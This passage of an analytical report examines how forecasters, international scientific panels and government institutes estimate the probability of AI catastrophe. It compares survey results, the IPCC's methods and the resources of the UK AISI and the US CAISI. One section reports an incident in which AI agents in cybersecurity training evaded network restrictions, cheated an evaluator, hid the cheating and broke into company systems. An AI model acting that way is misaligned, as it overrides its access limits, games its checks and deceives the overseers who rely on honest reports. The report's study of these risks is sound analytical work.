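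Most panels, like Delphi studies, let members revise their estimates over several rounds. The organisers then combine the answers, and for rare events the choice of method can change the result a lot. If five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50%, the median is 2%, the mean is 12.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds, another common choice, gives 2.5%.

If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the mean is the probability to act on. But the most worried forecaster accounts for 10 of its 12.5 percentage points, and that person may have been careless. Most studies report medians, which largely ignore how high the highest estimates are. Forecasts of dates require further judgement, because analysts must fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of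 AI timelines?*

### Superforecasters against specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that builds on Tetlock's work, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in AI, biology, nuclear war or other dangers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group of superforecasters or specialists, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

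Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked soon enough for payments for accuracy to motivate participants, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded them for predicting what other forecasters would say. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but it rewards them for agreeing with others rather than for being right.

The median answers on AI were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
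|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction, leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap between specialists' and superforecasters' estimates. Specialists may know more, but people who fear AI are also more likely to become specialists in its dangers. Superforecasters earned their title on questions where predicting little change is usually correct.

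The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out what would change people's minds. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

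Both groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their views as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance of some severe harm from AI and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI could become dangerous, so their record at predicting the speed of AI progress is especially relevant.

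### Asking thousands of researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led a much larger survey in 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those invited. They answered once, without discussion. To test the effect of wording, Grace's team gave each participant one of three questions about extinction:

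| Outcome to estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The median probability given for extinction through losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability can't logically be higher. Naming a specific route to disaster probably made the disaster easier to imagine. A developer or a critic could change the headline figure by a factor of two by choosing the wording, without misquoting anyone.

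Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

### The newest forecasts

A panel that answers repeatedly can show whether opinion is moving. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. From May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked about catastrophe, using nearly the same threshold as the 2022 tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic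 Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the medians without either assumption:

| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarised the difference between slow and rapid progress as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference is more than twelvefold for the period to 2030, which matters most to regulators now.

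The experts' 5% by 2100 is lower than the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022, but this does not show that experts have become less worried, because LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers, who were not among the tournament's AI specialists. The best evidence of a change in views comes from a question that the same people answered twice, about how important AI will be by 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares their answers from mid-2025 with those from April and May 2026. They answered on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a technology like credit cards and 8 is one like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the average for superforecasters, who started out more sceptical, rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

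The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median of four leading models put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are more than twice the human experts' estimates. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, so these numbers deserve some weight. But OpenAI and Anthropic built all four models. GPT-6 Astra's estimate is not clearly independent of OpenAI, which trained it and could influence how it answers such questions. The estimates were not all low, though. For 2050, they ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

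### What people thought they were answering

Small changes in definition can produce very different forecasts. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every job. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs, although a job is a collection of tasks.

Organisers can also misreport a panel's forecasts. One LEAP question asked participants to predict what share of the panel would later judge a scenario to have come true. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of the scenario and corrected this after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. A participant can be certain that a quarter of the panel will judge a scenario to have come true without believing that it has a one in four chance of happening.

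On a lower-stakes version of the catastrophe question, the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, with a quarter of that chance falling before 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of 16% by 2031. In the Delphi study of 272 experts, the average estimate for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years was 21.5%, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026).

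These figures are hard to reconcile. The Delphi study set a far higher threshold for deaths than LEAP did and the same threshold for financial losses, so LEAP's figure should be higher. The Delphi experts may have counted slow or intangible harms, and they were assuming business as usual. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that when they assumed practical mitigations instead, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. An International Business Times headline misreported a probability of about one in five as a finding about one in five scientists.

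### Who answers

An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the first question that Grace's team asked, three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to self-selection, because the audience chose to attend. Self-selection also affects expert surveys, though less visibly. Grace's team offered payment and revealed little about the topic in the invitation so that researchers who were not already worried would also respond, but most of those invited did not respond.

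*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources. A panel of people who know these ideas would be better informed, but would also include more people who studied them because they were already worried.

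Some experts also work for the industry they are assessing. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, of whom 57 work in industry, 63 are computer scientists, 60 are economists and 97 do research at policy think tanks. Using the median limits how much any one group can distort the result. If all 57 industry experts gave absurdly low answers, the panel's median would fall at about the 37th percentile of the other experts' answers instead of the 50th. If all 97 think-tank researchers gave absurdly high answers, it would rise to the 77th. A panel can therefore withstand some bias from developers better than a single paid assessor can, but its organisers should publish each group's median separately so that readers can check for it.

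### The record on AI

The tournament's first results let us compare the two groups' forecasts with what happened. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had given to the AI progress that occurred:

| What AI achieved | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
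| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by much more. Yet across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, specialists by more. For example, specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters tended to expect little change, which made them more accurate than specialists on carbon capture and less accurate on AI.

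Newer forecasts have had the same trouble. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR reported a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

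In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist, compares many such forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This favours the developers, since the people with the most inside knowledge were the best at predicting what AI would be able to do. But it is much weaker evidence that they can judge the danger, and leaders who are raising money have a reason to predict fast progress whether or not they expect it.

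The pattern of underestimation has exceptions. Forecasters overestimated progress on at least one benchmark in 2025, though Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests this may have been chance. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. A sceptic can fairly argue that a catastrophe is an effect on the world, like unemployment, and that people who overestimate how quickly AI abilities lead to such effects will overestimate the risk.

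### From next year to 2100

Accurate short-term forecasters in the tournament disagreed about 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Accuracy up to 2025 therefore can't yet be used to identify the more credible estimate for 2100. The finding is only weak evidence that skill doesn't matter, because 38 questions measure skill poorly and the participants' scores were close together.

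More fundamentally, scoring well on short-term questions where little changed doesn't show whether a forecaster would recognise an unprecedented event approaching. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicts no change, and that algorithm would never predict a catastrophe.

The record is more useful for correcting one input, the speed of AI progress. Suppose a forecaster gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance and the slow one 80%, and accepted LEAP's medians for each. The risk of catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If the surprises of 2025 and 2026 raised the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the risk would nearly double, to 6.8%. Sceptics who were wrong about speed therefore have a good reason to raise their estimates. But 6.8% is still far below the concerned group's 20%, which was for an even worse outcome, so past errors about speed can't settle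 the argument about what very capable AI would do.

### Risk if a capability appears

A conditional forecast avoids some of this difficulty. Forecasters estimate the risk on the assumption that AI has gained a particular ability, so they don't have to guess when it will. Someone else tests whether AI has that ability.

The best example is a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. (LLMs are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.) It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% under several hypothetical AI capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory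 problems.

A forecaster whose overall estimate for 2028 was 0.3% can't have thought this capability more than 20% likely by then, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%. The median expert did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. An expert who accepted this result and stood by the earlier answers had to raise the overall estimate fivefold, to 1.5%.

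The experts also estimated that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, combined with stronger safeguards on AI models, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. A government can use this estimate to judge what it could gain by acting, which it could not do with a rating of "low".

In this arrangement, the developer runs the test and reports a score that outsiders can check, while a panel with no stake in the model supplies the probability. The developer could still run the test badly on purpose, but an outsider with access to the model can repeat it. The panel agrees on the probabilities before anyone knows the score, which also prevents later arguments about what a bad result means.

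These forecasts are weakest where they infer danger from test results. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial in mid-2025 in which novices attempted real laboratory work with or without LLMs. The LLMs gave no significant advantage on the main tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028 after seeing the results. A test of hard virology questions had implied a fivefold increase in risk, but answering such questions is clearly not the same as helping a beginner grow a virus. The forecasters expected the risk of an outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from LLMs. Superforecasters had also predicted the trial's result better than the biosecurity and virology experts, although the experts had been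 better at predicting AI benchmark results.

People can also misread a conditional forecast as a claim about cause. A world in which AI matches top virologists probably also has better hacking tools, more freely available models and faster science, all of which could raise the 1.5%. Blocking that ability alone might therefore reduce the risk by much less than 1.2 percentage points. Alexander lists conditional questions first among the problems that AI forecasters have yet to master.

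### Building the estimate from parts

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, asks experts narrower questions and calculates the risk from their answers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses expert elicitation for nuclear plants. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes SaferAI's general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

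SaferAI first uses past attacks and intelligence on hackers to estimate the harm each kind of attack would cause without AI. It then asks how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. In an invented example, 50 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $2 million of damage per success would cause $100 million in annual losses. If an AI model raised the attempts to 30 per group and the success rate to 8%, annual losses would be $240 million, so the model would add $140 million.

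The experts connect these changes to benchmark scores. They might judge that a model able to solve hacking tasks of a certain difficulty would raise the success rate from 5% to 8%. When a new model comes out, anyone can enter its scores and get a new estimate. A critic who finds the result too high can dispute one factor instead of the whole conclusion.

The estimates still rest on limited expert evidence. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study of how much AI helps attackers, but it covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, SaferAI experimented with using language models to produce estimates, which a single expert reviewed for implausible values. The estimates are also mostly of ordinary criminal losses, for which there is evidence from past cases. The same method would have much less evidence to draw on for a loss of control over AI, which has no past cases.

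### One company's system

Panels almost never estimate the risk from one company's model, which a regulator needs to compare developers. LEAP's questions cover AI as a whole. The biorisk study's 1.5% is the risk if LLMs have the capability, and when five companies' models have it, the figure doesn't show how much each one contributes. SaferAI's risk models come closest, because they use one system's benchmark scores. But two systems with the same scores can pose very different risks if one company blocks dangerous requests and the other lets anyone download its model.

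A panel could account for such differences if the companies told it how often their safeguards fail and who gets past them, but it would then depend on the companies for access, as METR does.

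## International scientific panels

Governments play no part in most forecasting panels and have no duty to act on their figures. An international scientific panel may be harder for them to ignore, because governments commission its work and help choose its members. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Canada and France announced a similar panel for AI in 2018, but it became the Global Partnership on AI, which ran projects instead of regularly assessing the science. In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, revived the idea in the Financial Times. They wanted independent experts to tell governments what AI can do and make evidence-based predictions about what comes next.

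Two international bodies now do part of this job. Neither has published its own probability of an AI catastrophe.

### How the IPCC works

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and it synthesises climate science every five to seven years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008). It does no research of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected officers choose the authors, who assess published research. The 2021 volume on the physical science had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 works.

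Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. The IPCC (2024) requires the authors to answer every comment in writing and later publishes the answers. The 2021 volume drew about 78,000 comments.

Governments then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present. The IPCC (2024) explains in a second fact sheet that governments accept the underlying chapters without negotiating their sentences, and that accepting a chapter means agreeing it is comprehensive, objective and balanced. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* also describes an intermediate level, in which governments endorse a text section by section.

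A government that has approved every line of a summary can't easily dismiss it afterwards. The approval process also lets governments bargain over the wording, and some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel". The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence, but they have less power to keep a true sentence that a government wants to remove.

### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors use two scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out for the whole organisation. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. Confidence is how far the authors trust a finding, given the quality of the evidence and how well experts agree, and it has five levels from "very low" to "very high". Only the likelihood words stand for numbers, which GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports,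 lists as follows:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In 2021, the IPCC used both scales to estimate how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Its best estimate was 3°C, and it judged warming between 2°C and 5°C very likely. It had high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one, because the evidence is stronger against warming below 2°C than against warming above 5°C.

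Anthropic's risk ratings combine the level of risk and confidence in that estimate on a single scale. With two scales, the company could have kept its misalignment rating at "very low" in August 2026 and lowered its confidence instead. Readers would then have known that Anthropic had learned of a weakness in its reasoning rather than measured a larger danger.

The IPCC's likelihood scale would need changes before anyone used it for AI catastrophes. Its lowest term covers everything from 1% down to zero, so the same term would cover a 1% risk and Buhl and colleagues' illustrative tolerance of 1 in 10 million, which is 100,000 times smaller. The ranges also overlap, so the concerned group and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, at 20% and 0.12%, could both have signed a statement that catastrophe was "unlikely". That statement would have hidden a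 more than 160-fold difference between their estimates.

### The IPCC's record

In 2007 the IPCC published a badly wrong claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. After the error became public, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The council's 2010 review judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that reviewers had questioned the glacier claim and that the authors had not dealt with their comments properly.

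The council also found that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence, and that many conclusions about the effects of climate change did not specify a time period or a scenario. Public estimates of AI risk often omit these too. The IPCC issued new guidance for its next report, which it said addressed key parts of the council's recommendations. In 2011, 23 years after its founding, it also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

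Readers often misunderstand the likelihood words even when authors use them correctly. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from the panel's 2007 report conveyed. The answers were too close to 50% and varied with the volunteers' views on climate change. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same tendency across 24 countries. In both studies, printing the numerical range beside the word helped.

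Some volunteers in the first experiment misread the terms even with the IPCC's table in front of them, so officials who use the reports professionally and can look the words up may still misread them. In a report on AI risk, someone who reads "very unlikely" as 30% would think the danger several times greater than intended.

A different criticism is that the IPCC is too cautious. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, compared past projections with what happened and found that scientists had tended to underestimate several changes, including sea level rise. Brysse and colleagues attributed this to professional norms that lead scientists to value restraint and worry about seeming alarmist.

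The 2007 report shows how this can happen without anyone lowering an estimate. It projected that sea level would rise 18–59 cm by the end of the century, excluding any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because this was too poorly understood. The report disclosed the exclusion, but the range became more widely known than the caveat.

The IPCC's defenders can point to the record of temperature projections. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections from climate models published between 1970 and 2007, some of which the IPCC had used. Ten matched the later warming, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for emissions and other inputs that the modellers could not have known. The IPCC's restraint therefore doesn't seem to have biased all of its projections. It did most harm where the physics was poorly understood, as with ice. Nearly every route to an AI catastrophe is understood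 less well than that.

The IPCC has since found a way to include such dangers. In 2021 it wrote that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, but that it had low confidence in its understanding of the processes involved. It drew partly on published expert elicitation about ice sheets. An AI panel could do the same by describing a severe outcome, reporting how likely experts think it is and saying how poor the evidence is.

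### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a scientific report on the risks of general-purpose AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the full *International AI Safety Report*, by 96 experts, followed in January 2025. Because the field moves fast, Bengio's team published two shorter updates that autumn. The second, the *Second Key Update* (2025), covered safeguards and risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the aim was to keep decision-makers informed before the next full edition.

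More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), published in February. The UN, the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and 29 nations each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The report states on its opening pages that these advisers gave only technical feedback, and its authors had full discretion over the content. Governments could not remove sentences, which avoids the bargaining that the IPCC goes through, but they are also not committed to the report's conclusions.

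Bengio's team reports disagreement in words and has not adopted a numerical scale like the IPCC's. In the 2025 edition, the team wrote that some experts considered a loss of control over AI within the next several years implausible, others considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. This is a fair account of the field, but readers can't tell how many experts held each view or what they meant by "likely". The surveys described in the previous section could have provided this information.

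### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began as a recommendation by an advisory body to the Secretary-General, according to Minkara. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest throughout their terms.

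The Inquirer reported that the Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the objections. The United States voted against the appointments and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it feared that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest through a state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but asked its members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement.

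The American objection matters most in practice because, by the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. A developer there that refuses to share evidence with the panel has little reason to fear pressure from Washington. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. The panel's forty members come from every region, which gives it legitimacy with most governments but not with the United States, whose support it most needs to get access to developers' evidence.

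The General Assembly limited the panel to synthesising existing research and told it to inform policy without recommending any. It also excluded military AI from the panel's scope. The panel takes this exclusion to cover chemical and biological weapons insofar as they concern the military domain, so any overall estimate it gave of catastrophe risk would omit some of the most feared routes to catastrophe. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews its agreement on digital cooperation at its 82nd session.

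The panel first met in March 2026 and released its first report on July 1. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in the report that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but did not estimate how likely they were. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His statement, like Jack Clark's "non-zero chance", is consistent with almost any probability of catastrophe.

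The panel addressed the subject more directly in September, in a brief on the Hugging Face incident. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broken into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, states that it does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control.

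Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated the incident as a technical mystery when it was a failure of corporate oversight. They also complain that the panel's workings are opaque, eight months after Britain asked for published procedures. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had objected in July that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it.

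The dispute over blame affects any estimate of risk. If the agents misbehaved because of current training methods, the incident should raise the estimate for every company that uses similar methods, but if OpenAI was only careless with its network, it should mostly raise the estimate for OpenAI. The panel accepts that basic cybersecurity failed but considers the training problem more serious. Both causes were probably necessary, since the agents could escape only if they tried to and the network was insecure.

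Agreement between the UN panel and the Safety Report should count for less than agreement between two separate bodies. Bengio leads both, and Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist from India, is also involved in both. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main claims, including that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, so a warning that appears in both documents often comes from a single source.

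### Evidence that companies keep

The IPCC works from a large open literature, and oil companies don't control which temperature readings it can see. Dozens of research groups run their own climate models on the same standard experiments and publish the output, so outsiders can see where the models disagree and test them against decades of measurements. The groups share much of the underlying physics, and their models can also share errors.

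AI panels are in a much weaker position. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel itself cites Anthropic's announcement when describing how the company's Mythos model found old flaws in widely used software. An independent panel that may use only existing research can say that the evidence is thin, as this one does, but it can't collect more and will often have to repeat what a developer has published.

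There is also no shared model for AI that connects what a system can do to the harm that follows. Physicists can calculate how much heat extra carbon dioxide traps, but nobody can work out how much a given score on a virology test raises the chance of an epidemic. Plausible guesses can be far off, as shown by the trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage in the laboratory.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three to eight times between annual reports. Over five years, the IPCC's shortest cycle, it would grow about 380 times even at the slower rate. The panel described some of its figures on AI's research ability as a floor because the models had improved since the tests.

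The September brief suggests that a panel can work faster than this, since it appeared about two months after the incident ended. But the brief relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on METR's investigation. Without METR's investigation, the panel would have had only the companies' accounts.

### What a panel could supply

A panel could usefully start by defining terms. In its September brief, the UN panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. If the definition also included a harm threshold and a time period, forecasters and developers could answer the same question. A panel could also publish a likelihood scale with separate terms for 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If governments accepted the scale, a developer that wrote "very low" would have to choose a range or explain why it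 couldn't.

A panel could also publish general probabilities without doing its own research, by assessing existing estimates. The UN panel has done this for economics. It reported forecasts of AI's contribution to annual US productivity growth from a large group of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters. Their median forecast was about 1.2% by 2030, and up to 2.0% if AI progressed rapidly. The panel also noted that most of the disagreement was about how the economy would absorb AI rather than how fast AI would advance. It gave no comparable figures for catastrophe, although similar groups had been publishing them since 2023.

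The panel may have had good reasons for leaving out estimates of extinction risk. Productivity forecasts can be checked against data within a few years, but extinction estimates cannot. Printing a figure such as 5% under the UN's name would also make it seem more reliable than the underlying survey may justify. But the public still sees these figures in headlines, without the definitions. A table of published estimates, with the question each group answered and the panel's confidence in each estimate, would mislead fewer people than leaving the figures out.

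The IPCC's experience with the Atlantic overturning current is a reason not to expect much precision from an AI panel. In 2013 the IPCC judged it very unlikely, a chance of at most 10%, that the current would collapse this century. In 2021 it dropped the probability and said it had medium confidence that the current would not collapse before 2100. Better models had made it less willing to give a number. An AI panel that began with probabilities might also have to withdraw some of them.

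One developer's model is much harder for a panel to assess, because the members would need the same private information that forecasting panels lack. The General Assembly gave the UN panel no power to demand it. Even if a developer agreed to share it, the members would have less time for the work than METR does, and the 40 of them would have to reach broad agreement on the answer.

The panels' publication schedules also limit their usefulness to regulators. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on July 15, two weeks after the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of one of those models would have had to wait ten months for the panel's opinion, unless the panel chose to write a brief about it.

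## What government institutes are able to estimate

A government can pass a law that forces a company to hand over evidence, which no forecasting panel, nonprofit assessor or UN body can do. To turn that evidence into an estimate of catastrophe risk, the government also needs skilled staff, money to keep them, computing power for large tests, access to systems before release, classified information about people who might misuse them, and a method for converting test results into a probability. The bodies that test advanced AI for governments have some of these, in very different amounts, but none has an established method for converting test results into a probability.

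### Staff, money and powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the best equipped government institute. AISI lists £66 million in yearly funding, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing equipment, and access to leading models before release. The department had one AI researcher when the institute's chair arrived in June 2023, according to AISI (2024), and within a year the institute had more than 30.

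Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from a loan. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

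Nearly everyone involved thinks CAISI needs more funding. NIST (2026) requested an increase from $11 million to $28 million for the next financial year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year for the AI readiness tasks the government has already given it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee has advanced a bill to establish the center in law, but Transformer says that House budget rules capped its funding at $20 million.

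These sums are small compared with what developers spend. Anthropic's planned investment in its partnership with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, more than double AISI's whole budget. In 2025 AISI advertised research posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Anthropic's advertised salaries for research engineers started at around $300,000, excluding shares, and most US civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000. Governments have still attracted some very good people. AISI's leaders include former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. They have the skills needed to produce an official estimate, but they also have personal ties to developers, much like METR's.

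Neither institute can compel a developer to do anything. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has weaker technical resources but much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. The office buys some of its expertise from outside, and in 2025 it offered about €9 million in contracts for work on risks including loss of control.

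| Body | Resources | Access to unreleased models | Power to compel evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
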